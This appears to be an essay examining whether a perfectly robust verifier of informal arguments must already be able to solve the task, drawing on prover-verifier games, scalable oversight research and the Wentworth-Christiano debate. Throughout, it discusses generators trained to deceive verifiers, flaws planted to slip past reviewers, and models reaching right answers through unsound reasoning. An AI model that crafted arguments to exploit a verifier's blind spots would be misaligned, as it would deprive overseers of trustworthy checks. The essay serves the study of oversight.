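# Whether a fully robust verifier of informal arguments must already solve the underlying task

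## Generators, verifiers and informal arguments

A verifier is a person or a model that reads a question, a proposed answer and an argument for that answer, and then accepts or rejects it. Verifying is sometimes easy. To check a completed sudoku, a reader confirms that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once and that the grid matches the printed clues. This takes a few minutes and no talent for puzzles, even though finding the solution may have taken an hour, and a dishonest solver cannot get a wrong grid accepted.

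A ten-page memo arguing that a school district should cut its class sizes is harder to check, even if it starts from good evidence. In Tennessee's Project STAR, a randomised experiment, cutting average classes from 23 pupils to 15 raised test scores by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. The state then earmarked $5 million to shrink classes in its 17 poorest districts. Von Hippel and Wagner (2019), in *Does a successful randomized experiment lead to successful policy?*, found no evidence that scores in those districts rose, and doubted that classes had even become smaller. So a memo in favour of the programme could have quoted the experiment correctly, made no arithmetic errors and still been wrong. Joyce and Cartwright, in *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*, argue that a randomised trial gives little basis for moving from "it worked" to "it will work here". A reader can check the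 memo's citations and arithmetic, but she has no procedure for determining whether the district's schools are enough like those in the experiment, or whether the memo omits a consideration that would make the plan fail.

The generator is the person or model that produces an answer together with an argument for it. Computer scientists who study proofs call it the "prover". An informal argument is one made in ordinary language, with no complete list of permitted steps to check it against. The memo is an informal argument, and so is nearly everything a chatbot writes when a user asks it to explain itself. A proof in a mathematics journal is also informal, strictly speaking, although mathematicians agree far more than policy analysts do about what follows from what. A formal proof uses only steps from a fixed list, so a program can check it line by line.

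### Two senses of "wrong argument"

An argument is wrong in conclusion when its answer is false. Pierre de Fermat saw that the first five numbers of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime and conjectured that all such numbers are. In 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that the next one, 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417. The argument "the first five are prime, so they all are" is therefore wrong in conclusion.

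An argument's reasoning is wrong if at least one of its steps does not hold, even if the answer is correct. For example, striking out the 6 above and below the line in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid. The same step turns 36/64 into 3/4, when the true value is 9/16.

Language models produce such arguments quite often. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read solutions by a small model whose training had rewarded only correct final answers. The paper sorts the unsound routes to a right answer into six kinds and uses the digit-striking trick to illustrate one of them. In another kind, the "miracle step", the correct answer appears abruptly after a derivation that doesn't lead to it, probably in part because the model had memorised the answer. Larger models also gave unsound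 arguments for correct answers. On 32 questions that the small model had got right only through bad reasoning, the arguments were unsound for 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and for 12 of the 25 from o4-mini, another OpenAI model of that year.

In a strictly deductive argument, true premises and valid steps cannot lead to a falsehood, so a verifier that catches every bad step also catches every false conclusion. The steps of the class-size memo only make its conclusion likely, so a careful reader might find no fault in it and the policy might still fail. Conversely, a marker with the answer key can reject every argument with a false conclusion without reading it, but will also pass the one about 16/64, which reaches a true conclusion by a bad step.

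Which sense researchers use depends partly on what they can measure. It is easy to compare a final number with a known answer, but a theorem to be proved often has no final number. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to write proofs, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2* they trained a verifier to judge reasoning, using experts' grades of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

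### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it accepts no wrong argument, and complete if it accepts every correct one. Neither property is useful alone, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

Both terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power, who may be dishonest, tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a version for yes-or-no questions. Let x be a question, f(x) its correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), p(x) the message prover p sends, and v(x, p(x)) the verifier's verdict after reading it.

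- Completeness: there is a prover p such that, for every x, v(x, p(x)) = f(x).
- Soundness: for every prover p and every x, if v(x, p(x)) = 1, then f(x) = 1.

Completeness requires only one good prover, but soundness must hold against every possible prover. For any text, some possible prover would send it, so soundness in this sense covers every possible text, including texts no one would think of writing. It also concerns only conclusions, so answering "yes" to a nonsensical argument does not violate it if "yes" is correct.

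A verifier is complete in the strong sense if it accepts every correct argument, including one that runs to a thousand pages in unfamiliar notation. Weak completeness requires only that it accept at least one correct argument for each question, so the generator has to find a form the verifier can follow. Anil and colleagues use the weak sense, and little seems lost by this, because a supervisor can reasonably ask a capable system for arguments that the verifier can follow. A fully robust verifier is then one that is sound against every possible argument and still accepts some correct argument for each question.

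Nobody has a fully robust verifier of informal arguments. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) say that neither people nor models can be perfectly sound or complete in informal domains. They settle for a verifier with a low rate of false acceptances when a model from the same family makes a limited effort to deceive it. This is partial robustness, meaning that the verifier is sound only against some generators, up to some amount of effort at deception, on some questions, or within some error rate.

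When the verifier is a person, carelessness matters as well as deceit. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a reviewer who checks a claim piece by piece and sometimes makes mistakes. They require that the reviewer accept a false claim with probability at most δ, and accept a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. These guarantees are hard to meet together because each extra check makes the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but also gives her another chance to reject a true one. If she wrongly fails a good item one time in fifty, independently each time, and a single failure means rejection, she will accept a true claim that must pass fifty checks only about 36 percent of the time.

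### The generator–verifier gap

The generator–verifier gap is the amount by which checking an answer is easier than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that psychologists have long known of a similar difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. In computer science, the gap appears in the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class for which it can quickly check a "yes" answer, given the right evidence. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger, which would mean that some answers are easier to check than to find, but no one has proved it.

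The gap between the effort of solving a task and the effort of checking a solution varies widely. In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking can also take far longer than proposing a solution. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Wei considers a task easy to verify when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it.

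Wei also points out that preparation can widen the gap. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do much the same for a program. This is useful, but it moves some of the work to the preparation, since somebody had to solve the competition problem to write the key.

### Why the supervision of AI leans on the gap

Developers train many AI systems by having people, or models standing in for people, score the outputs, and then making high-scoring outputs more likely. For an easy task, the supervisor could have done the work herself. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) contrast such tasks with ones that people cannot perform but can still judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip, and liken the two cases to P and NP. For still harder tasks, people cannot judge the result either, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or a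 flaw is too subtle to notice. For these, the paper proposes a debate between two models before a human judge.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Kirchner and colleagues write that many of its methods share the hypothesis that judging is easier than generating. Jan Leike stated this hypothesis most confidently in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he was at OpenAI. He wrote that "evaluation is easier than generation" is a very general principle and that it holds for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If he is right, AI systems could do most of that research and people could check it.

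Leike's best figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and its reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees nevertheless agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is decent evidence that quick reviews carry some signal, but weaker evidence that the reviewers were right, since two committees can make the same mistake and most authors don't deliberately plant errors.

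Leike concedes that material constructed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary material. For example, an attacker can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know the trick would approve the code. Leike adds that if a reviewer distrusts a program too much to run it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw, in which case evaluation would no longer be easier than generation.

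Later work narrows the hope further. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a verifier to be sound, efficient and resistant to a generator trained to exploit it, and finds these properties together only where formal rules determine the result, as in proof-checking software, running programs and games. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many alignment research tasks have no clear criteria and that human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Training on human approval then leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic than ever about alignment as a whole, but in *Alignment is not solved* he reported little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks like these and stressed that current methods depend heavily on people being able to read and understand what models produce.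 According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

### Training a verifier against a generator that wants to fool it

One way to make a verifier more robust is to train it against an opponent. Anil and colleagues introduced this idea as the prover–verifier game, in which two neural networks learn together. The verifier is rewarded for giving the correct answer, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier outputs "yes", correct or not. In one of their tasks, the verifier must determine the colour of a single plus sign in a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue pixels. It can see only part of the grid, so the prover sends it coordinates. If the plus has the colour the prover is arguing for, the prover points to it. Otherwise, the prover points to whatever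 patch looks most convincing, and the verifier has to reject it. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover, and even the raw messages, to deceive it. The verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" verdicts that were correct, stayed between 0.99 and 1.0, against a reported 0 for a verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover. They caution that the verifier might still accept wrong proofs that their search did not find.

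Kirchner and colleagues later applied the method to language models, using grade-school math problems with known answers. Training the verifier depends on those answers, because without them nobody could label which solutions were wrong. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also gives the correct answer to the model that argues for false ones, so that this model can be sure its answer is wrong without having to solve the problem.

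Suppose this kind of training continued until no wrong argument, however clever, could get past the verifier. In the pixel task, the verifier would have to recognise a plus when shown one, but would never have to search the grid. But Anil and colleagues also describe a degenerate outcome, the "trivial verifier". If the verifier receives the question before its strategy is fixed, it can give the correct answer and ignore the prover, so no argument can fool it. According to the equivalence claim, a fully robust verifier of informal arguments must likewise be able to solve the task already, so to reject every wrong memo about cutting class sizes, it would have to be able to work out for itself whether the cuts will help.

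## The argument that a fully robust verifier must know the answer

In its strongest form, the argument for the equivalence claim has four premises:

1. Informal arguments can go wrong in unlimited ways, so no finite list of checks will catch every wrong one.
2. For some wrong answers, there is an argument that looks as good as a right one to anyone who does not know the answer.
3. A verifier that rejects this argument must therefore be using knowledge of the answer.
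4. A verifier that does this for every question knows every answer, so checking is no easier than solving.

Logicians have long found evidence for premise 1. Aristotle listed thirteen ways an argument can seem to refute a claim without doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole kept eight in their 1662 logic textbook and added others, such as overlooking an alternative. In the nineteenth century Augustus De Morgan, quoted by Boumans and Hon in *Introduction*, wrote that there was no classification of the ways of arriving at an error and doubted that there ever could be. *Formalism and Informalism in Theories of Reasoning and Argument* describes judging arguments as an art that rules can improve but never fully capture. Even a perfect judge of inferences would need general knowledge of the world to tell whether the premises were true.

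But errors can be endlessly varied and still easy to see. A reader may recognise a bad step that belongs to no known category, so the argument depends more on premise 2. Aristotle compared people with little experience of arguments to people looking at things from a distance. One of his examples of a fallacy is that 5 is 2 and 3, 2 is even and 3 is odd, so 5 is both even and odd. Anyone who looks closely can see the error. Premise 2 requires an argument that survives close inspection by a reader who lacks only the answer.

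Suppose two school districts receive the same memo in favour of smaller classes, identical except for the district's name. The plan would work in one district but not in the other, where the only extra teachers available are so weak that they would cancel the benefit. If the memo does not mention hiring, a reader cannot tell from the text which argument is right. To accept the first memo and reject the second, she must know something about the two districts that is almost enough to answer whether the plan would work in each.

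She could, however, reject both. A fully robust verifier only has to accept one right argument for each question, so it may reject every memo that leaves out hiring and wait for a better one. Premise 2 is therefore too weak. For the conclusion to follow, every right argument that the verifier might accept must have a wrong counterpart that looks just as good. This must also be true for every question, because otherwise the verifier has to know the answers only to the questions where such counterparts exist. With both changes, the argument is valid and premise 3 becomes true almost by definition, so the remaining dispute is about whether the counterparts exist.

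Each of the three main replies rejects a different premise. Supporters of step checking, in which the verifier judges each step from the question and the earlier steps, deny premise 2. They argue that if every wrong argument contains a step that a careful reader can see is bad, no wrong argument looks as good as a right one. Others want to add a critic, a person or model that points out flaws. They deny premise 3, because a verifier who could never have found a flaw herself may still recognise it when the critic shows it to her, and she can then reject the argument without knowing the answer. People who think partial robustness is enough can grant premises 1 to 3, but they object to the words "for every question" in premise 4, since a supervisor may only need a verifier that resists the generators she uses on the questions she asks.

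### Three grounds for rejecting an argument

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what a verifier can base a rejection on. The verifier might find a flaw in the argument, know independently of the argument that the conclusion is false, or require something that a wrong argument cannot have.

**Finding a flaw.** In 1975 the philosopher Gerald Massey defended a close relative of premise 3. He held that the only way to show that an argument is invalid, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from its premises, is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion false. If he was right, a reader who did not know whether the conclusion was false could never show that the argument was invalid. He reasoned that an argument that fits an invalid pattern may also fit a valid one. Finocchiaro, in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments*, repeats James Oliver's 1967 example: if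 something is red, then everything is red; everything is red; so something is red. This has the pattern "if p then q; q; therefore p", a textbook fallacy, but the conclusion does follow, because if everything is red then something is.

*The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms* (Bowles 1999) discusses arguments such as "Few logic papers are too long, so this logic paper is too long." A reader can see that the premise makes the conclusion improbable. Bowles allows for exceptions, such as premises that contradict themselves, but in ordinary cases the pattern alone shows that the argument is invalid. The reader can therefore reject this argument without knowing whether the paper is too long, so premise 3 is false of arguments with a visible flaw.

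Finding flaws helps a verifier less when it has to accept an argument. Finocchiaro reports the philosopher Michael Scriven's remark that unsafe brakes are reason enough to reject a car, but a car must have a whole list of good qualities to deserve acceptance. A verifier that accepts an argument because it found no flaw is sound only if the argument has none. The memo that omits hiring has no bad step of the kind Bowles describes, so its reader would have to notice the omission.

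Someone who knows that an argument's conclusion is false can reject the argument without finding the error. Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise with a head start, because each time he reaches the place where the tortoise was, it has moved on. People knew that fast runners overtake slow ones, so they rejected this argument for some two thousand years before mathematicians had a good theory of infinite sums. G. E. Moore used the same method in philosophy. He was more certain that he had two hands than of the premises in any argument that nobody can know such things, so he concluded that one of those premises must be false.

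A verifier that rejects arguments in Moore's way uses knowledge of the answer, as premise 3 requires, so its belief about the answer has to be correct. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct solution to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show in which switching doors doubles the chance of winning. Thousands of readers, many with doctorates, wrote to tell her she was wrong. They were just as confident as people who reject Zeno, and a verifier that relied on such confidence would reject correct arguments for surprising answers. *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments* (2021) makes a related objection to philosophers who use Moore's method against moral error theory, the view that no moral claim is true. It distinguishes presumptive support, which roughly entitles someone to hold a belief, from dialogical support, which roughly allows them to use it against someone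 who disputes it. It concludes that these philosophers have given only presumptive support for a claim that needs dialogical support.

A verifier can also know that one answer is false without knowing the right one. Suppose a student says that 347 × 268 = 92,986. A quick test is to add up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit remains. This turns 347 into 5 and 268 into 7. Their product is 35, which becomes 8, so a correct answer must also become 8. The student's answer becomes 7, which shows that it is wrong without anyone doing the full multiplication. But the test also passes 92,969, which is wrong because the correct product is 92,996. The test takes little work because it excludes only some wrong answers. If a verifier could exclude every wrong answer by such tests, only the right one would remain, so the tests together would determine it.

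A person may also doubt a conclusion because of who is defending it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide between two experts who disagree. He traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments of the two experts (including the experts' credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

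Much of what an expert says is "esoteric" in Goldman's terms, meaning that the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. She will also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert has a rebuttal to every point while the other never answers, and infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification. The novice has reasons to think the expert has good reasons, without having those reasons herself.

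So a novice can reasonably reject a conclusion without being able to work out the answer, which counts against premise 3. But a deceiver can fake most of this evidence. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are, and that the agreement of many people adds little if they all follow one guru. A generator with a perfect record can still lie on the next question. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling the issue for themselves, but is more sceptical that they can reliably reach a better justified judgement. Evidence about the speaker cannot be enough, because soundness has to hold even against a fluent liar with excellent credentials.

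**Asking for something a wrong argument cannot supply.** Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend says that they have different colours. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. Her friend can always tell if the balls differ, but if they are identical he can only guess, and his chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. She can reject his claim at the first wrong reply because she knows whether she swapped the balls, even though she has found no flaw in an argument and doesn't know what colour they are.

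This is a simple interactive proof. As *How to prove false statements? (Part 2)* explains, a cheating prover may pass one challenge but is unlikely to pass every time the challenge is repeated. The method also relies on an honest verifier who asks good challenges, which is easy to arrange with two balls and much harder with a memo. The reader could ask the school district to run a trial first, but a trial would take at least a year and might mislead. She would have to know which demands a wrong memo cannot meet. That could be easier than knowing whether smaller classes will help, but in an informal domain nobody can prove to her that her list of demands is complete.

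Premise 3 is therefore false as a general statement about rejecting arguments. It could still be true of arguments whose flaws the verifier cannot detect and that meet every demand it can make. Defenders of the equivalence claim need such arguments to exist for every question, however the verifier chooses its demands. The four premises give no reason to believe they do.

### Four senses of "already solves the task"

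The conclusion is also ambiguous. When people say that a fully robust verifier "already solves the task", they may mean any of four things.

The weakest version of the equivalence claim is that the verifier's verdicts determine the answer. Take a question x with one right answer. A fully robust verifier accepts some argument for that answer and, because it is sound, accepts no argument for any other. The right answer is therefore the only y for which v(x, y, a) = 1 for some argument a, where v is the verifier's verdict and 1 means "accept". This version is true but trivial, because it follows directly from the definitions and doesn't imply that the verifier has already solved the task. The rules of sudoku likewise determine the solution to a well-made puzzle, but a person can know the rules without having solved it.

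A stronger claim is that someone could extract the answer by search, giving the verifier every possible answer with every possible argument, shortest first, until it accepted one. This works in principle if the verifier is a program that always finishes and a right argument of finite length exists. But there are about 10^143 texts of 100 characters made up of lower-case letters and spaces, and a good argument is usually longer than that. Whether such a search counts as the verifier solving the task is open to dispute. If the verifier is human, the search also depends on her judging the trillionth text as carefully as the first. If the verifier is interactive, there is no single text to try, so the search has to cover ways of replying to challenges.

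Whether the answer can be extracted with little computation matters more for supervising AI. If it can, a developer who has built the verifier has nearly built a solver, and the generator adds little. Premises 1 to 4 do not show that the search would be short. If P and NP differ, some problems allow no short search, and only a formal reduction from solving to checking could show that a particular task is not one of them.

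Finally, the claim may be that the verifier has the skill a solver needs. A pupil can check Euler's factorisation of 4,294,967,297 just by multiplying. To find the factor 641 quickly, it helps to know also that every prime factor of this number is one more than a multiple of 64, which leaves only four smaller primes to try. By contrast, to judge the class-size memo well, a reader has to know how schools hire, where they would put the extra classrooms, and what else the money could buy, and an analyst who knew all that could probably have written the memo. The equivalence claim is most plausible in this sense and for tasks like the memo. But it then concerns how much knowledge the two jobs share, and even if they share most of it, one may take far less time than the other.

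### The dispute about ciphers

The closest published debate took place in 2022, in the comments on Jan Leike's post proposing a "minimal viable product" for alignment. This would be an AI system good enough to help researchers find better alignment methods, so that they wouldn't have to solve the whole problem at once. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that developers who select research proposals for looking good to a human reviewer also select proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Wentworth wrote that evaluation is not easier than generation where Goodhart effects are the main problem.

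Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, thought it unclear how large the problem was for alignment research. He saw a huge gap between recognising good work and producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, even without formal statements to check. He thought the gap was smaller in fields that rest on complicated judgements, and he placed alignment somewhere in between. Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy only where researchers already have a robust mathematical formulation of what they care about, and that alignment has none yet. Christiano replied that such formulations are much easier to recognise than to come up with. In his view, Wentworth had shown that recognition is not trivial, but not that it is as hard as generation.

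Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital money, thought the history of cryptography and philosophy showed that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws. If they learn to distrust their first impression and keep looking for flaws, they still need to know when it is safe to stop. Christiano said there was basically no question that recognising a good cipher or an attack on a cipher is easier than inventing one, even though people often make mistakes.

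Wei Dai then compared two parts of the work behind AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the world's data. Cryptographers first had to learn what makes a cipher good, which included discovering the attacks it would have to withstand. He guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps 10 percent as much effort. Cryptographers still cannot prove that AES is secure. He argued that if they ever learned to recognise a secure cipher for certain, finding one would be trivial compared with all the earlier work.

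Wei Dai and Christiano were partly measuring different things. Wei Dai counted the effort of learning to recognise good ciphers, which a field makes once before using the skill on many ciphers. Christiano compared the effort of judging a cipher with the effort of inventing one. Even if most of the effort went into learning to recognise good ciphers, as Wei Dai guessed, judging the next cipher could still take less work than designing it. His 10 percent was also a rough guess, and much of what designers learned about attacks helped them to invent ciphers as well as to judge them.

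More recent work in cryptography supports Wei Dai's doubts about declaring a cipher secure. In NTU's *Finding the Keys to the Kingdom*, the cryptanalyst Professor Guo says that nobody can prove AES absolutely secure, and that people trust it because researchers keep looking for a fatal flaw and have not found one. In 2026 Anthropic's AI models found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had a real chance of becoming a standard. According to *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, it very likely won't become one now.

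Another result from that year supports Christiano's point about attacks. The security researchers Nasr and Carlini used an AI model to improve on earlier attacks against a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full cipher's ten or more. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) stresses that the attack is not practical and AES remains safe to use. In early runs, the model concluded that cryptographers had studied AES too thoroughly to leave an easy improvement. Finding the improvement took about $100,000 of AI usage and repeated instructions to keep trying. Checking it was easier but incomplete. People could audit the central idea fairly directly, but the whole attack would take at least 2^89 steps, so they could only run smaller experiments.

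A reviewer can inspect a specific attack on a cipher, but has no similar object to inspect when the claim is that no practical attack exists. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* noticed the same difference when asking AI models whether a paper lacked an important idea. The commenter can usually verify a gap that a model names, but has no way to confirm that nothing is missing when a model says the paper looks good. An argument for a plan usually depends on a claim that is hard to confirm for the same reason, that no overlooked consideration would make the plan fail.

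A perfect test for secure ciphers would make finding one trivial only if secure ciphers were common. If one candidate design in a thousand were secure, a designer could expect to find one after about a thousand tries. She might need fewer if she added rounds to a single design until the test accepted it, since extra rounds usually make a cipher harder to break. If only one candidate in 10^30 were secure, she would still have to do nearly all the work of finding it.

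## Whether a sound verifier can be turned into a solver

Anyone with a sound verifier can search for answers by submitting arguments until one passes, just as a cipher designer with a perfect security test could try designs until one passed. The search ends only if the verifier accepts something, so the equivalence claim requires weak completeness as well as soundness. Weak completeness requires the verifier to accept only one argument per question, so it can still reject any number of other correct arguments. John Wentworth and Paul Christiano disagreed about how useful it is to allow these rejections.

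### The program that halts

Wentworth has argued that checking is not, in general, easier than producing. In his view, people who believe it is are generalizing from problems in NP, which by definition are problems where a correct "yes" is easy to check.

His counterexample is the task of generating a computer program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do. But verification is impossible, because no program can determine, for every program it receives, whether that program halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the core of the proof is short. Suppose a program H always gave the correct verdict. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of the verdict, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". Whatever H outputs about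 D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

Christiano replied that it is sometimes easier to make a thing with a given property than to judge a borderline case, and that an everyday example would show this just as well. Someone who has to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall, but someone who has to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs very precise instruments and a definition of the pile's height. The person who ordered the pile doesn't have to measure it, because she can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a customer who wants a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. She can send it back without deciding whether the axioms are consistent.

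Wentworth thought the example was more about adversaries than borderline cases. A verifier has to work for any input, and an opponent who chooses the input will look for one that seems fine but isn't, so nobody will ask for another try. He applied this to peer review, which he thought takes less work than writing a paper only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried the death penalty, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if errors carried the death penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He granted that checking arbitrary software for security is much harder than writing secure software, but he thought work in a checkable form would still be extremely useful, particularly with AI systems helping to point out flaws.

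Christiano's policy of sending things back holds up against any adversary when the verifier is checking that programs halt. A verifier could accept only programs with no loops or recursion. All such programs halt, and a simple scan of the code can identify them. The verifier would reject nearly every useful program, but a generator who only has to supply some halting program can always satisfy it. The policy is safe here because the scan does not depend on whether the program looks as if it halts. A reader who sends back every memo she finds unclear has no such scan and relies on her own sense of what is clear, which an adversary would try to exploit.

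Wentworth's generator also supplies its program without any argument, and an argument can make verification much easier. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is much harder to tell whether a very large number is the product of exactly two primes, because the known methods amount to factoring it. If the generator also supplies the two primes, the verifier only has to multiply them and test that each is prime, which a computer can do quickly. A supervisor can demand such evidence whenever she knows what would settle the question.

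In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth doubts that verification is generally easy. He expects the work people hand over to AI to be bad in ways that matter but are not obvious, as he thinks most of the goods in his house are, because people don't fully understand what they want or know what to pay attention to. If he did think verification was generally easy, handing alignment work to AI would make total sense to him.

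### From a solver to a verifier

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that Wentworth's example fixes in advance what counts as a proof. P and NP classify problems rather than forms of proof, so a fair comparison allows any sound and complete form of proof. Checking is then never harder than solving. Suppose an algorithm G finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. We can define a new form of proof that is always a blank page. The verifier checks it by running G on the question and accepting if G finds a proof in the original form, which takes about as long as running G alone.

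Like the "trivial verifier" in prover–verifier games, Kosoy's verifier works out the answer itself, so it is no use to a supervisor who has no solver. It also doesn't support the equivalence claim, which goes in the opposite direction, from a verifier to a solver. Kosoy called this part of the observation trivial because it only restates that every problem in P is also in NP. The substantial claim is that for some problems, checking is feasible with a suitable form of proof, but finding a proof of any form is infeasible. Kosoy thought there were arguably many such problems.

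The construction would fail if the verifier had to accept every right answer, because a solver that produces one right answer does not show whether a different answer is also right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of producing two graphs, or networks of points joined by lines, that differ in structure. A solver can draw one graph with three lines and another with four. But when two large graphs have equally many points and lines, deciding whether they are the same graph drawn differently can be laborious, and no known method is fast in every case. (The paper calls this problem NP-hard, but nobody has proved that.) A verifier that had to accept every right pair would have to solve this problem, while one that only has to accept at least one right pair can count the lines and reject any pair with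 equal counts.

### Searching for an argument that the verifier accepts

A verifier can be turned into a solver by drawing candidates at random until the verifier accepts one. If S is the set of all candidates and A is the set the verifier accepts, this search takes |S|/|A| calls to the verifier on average, so it is shorter when the verifier accepts more candidates. Chandak and colleagues derive this formula for bare answers, and it also applies to answers that come with arguments.

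Under Christiano's policy, the verifier sends back any argument that is hard to check. It therefore accepts fewer arguments, so A shrinks while S stays the same, and a blind search takes longer. A stricter verifier is less help to someone who doesn't know how to write arguments it will accept.

But when there are few candidates, the search is short. The verifier that Chandak and colleagues describe sees a question and an answer, but no argument. Two calls to it are always enough to solve a yes-or-no question, and a multiple-choice question takes at most one call per option. Someone who can reliably judge the bare word "yes" already knows the answer. So if checking an answer to a yes-or-no question is easier than solving the question, the argument must make it easier, and the searcher has to find that argument among an enormous number of possible texts.

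The equivalence claim is correct to this extent: if the verifier is a program, it can be fully robust only on tasks that some program could solve, given unlimited time. The question of whether a given program halts shows why. If the program halts, the generator can state the number of steps, and the verifier can check by running the program for that many steps. Suppose that for every program that runs forever, there were also some argument that a sound verifier would accept. A program could then settle the question for any program by going through all the arguments for both answers, shortest first, until the verifier accepted one. This search might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would always end, and Turing proved that no program can settle the halting question in every case. So no program that always finishes can be a fully robust verifier for halting questions.

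Searching also magnifies small failures of soundness. Suppose one in a billion candidate arguments is right, and the verifier accepts one in a million of the wrong ones. For every right argument, about a thousand wrong ones will pass, so the first argument to pass is almost certainly wrong. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger when a model gets feedback from a verifier. If the verifier reports a fault in step five, the model will tend to replace that step and keep trying until something passes. Even if the verifier was accurate on the model's original arguments, it may still be wrong about the one that finally passes.

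In practice, people use a model to propose arguments rather than searching blindly. If the model produces an acceptable argument one time in a hundred, about a hundred attempts will do, however many texts are possible. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, works roughly this way. A language model proposes programs, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* notes that this can look like "overfitting" to a single problem, which would be a fault in ordinary machine learning but does no harm when the problem is unsolved and valuable. The verifier helps produce a solver here, but much of the skill comes from the language model, since applying the same tests to random text would find nothing.

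### A verifier that knows the route

Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem can use some verifiers to find the solution quickly. Balcan and colleagues, who mainly study how many examples it takes to learn a verifier, consider verifiers that read an argument one step at a time. A problem x has a set Σ of possible steps and a "gold standard" set of approved arguments, each T steps long. After every step the verifier outputs YES or NO, and it accepts the argument if every output is YES.

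The paper distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is stepwise sound if it outputs YES only when the steps so far are the beginning of some approved argument. It is overall sound if every finished argument it accepts is approved. An overall sound verifier can therefore output YES to a step from which no approved argument can be reached, as long as it outputs NO by the time the argument ends.

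Suppose that a problem has exactly one approved argument, and that a stepwise sound verifier accepts it. A solver can submit each possible first step until the verifier outputs YES, keep that step, and then find the second step and each later one in the same way. This produces the whole argument in at most T × |Σ| queries, where T is the number of steps and |Σ| is the number of options for each step. For an argument with 20 steps and 50 options for each, that is 1,000 queries. Trying all 50^20 (about 10^34) candidate arguments at a billion a second would take about 300 quadrillion years.

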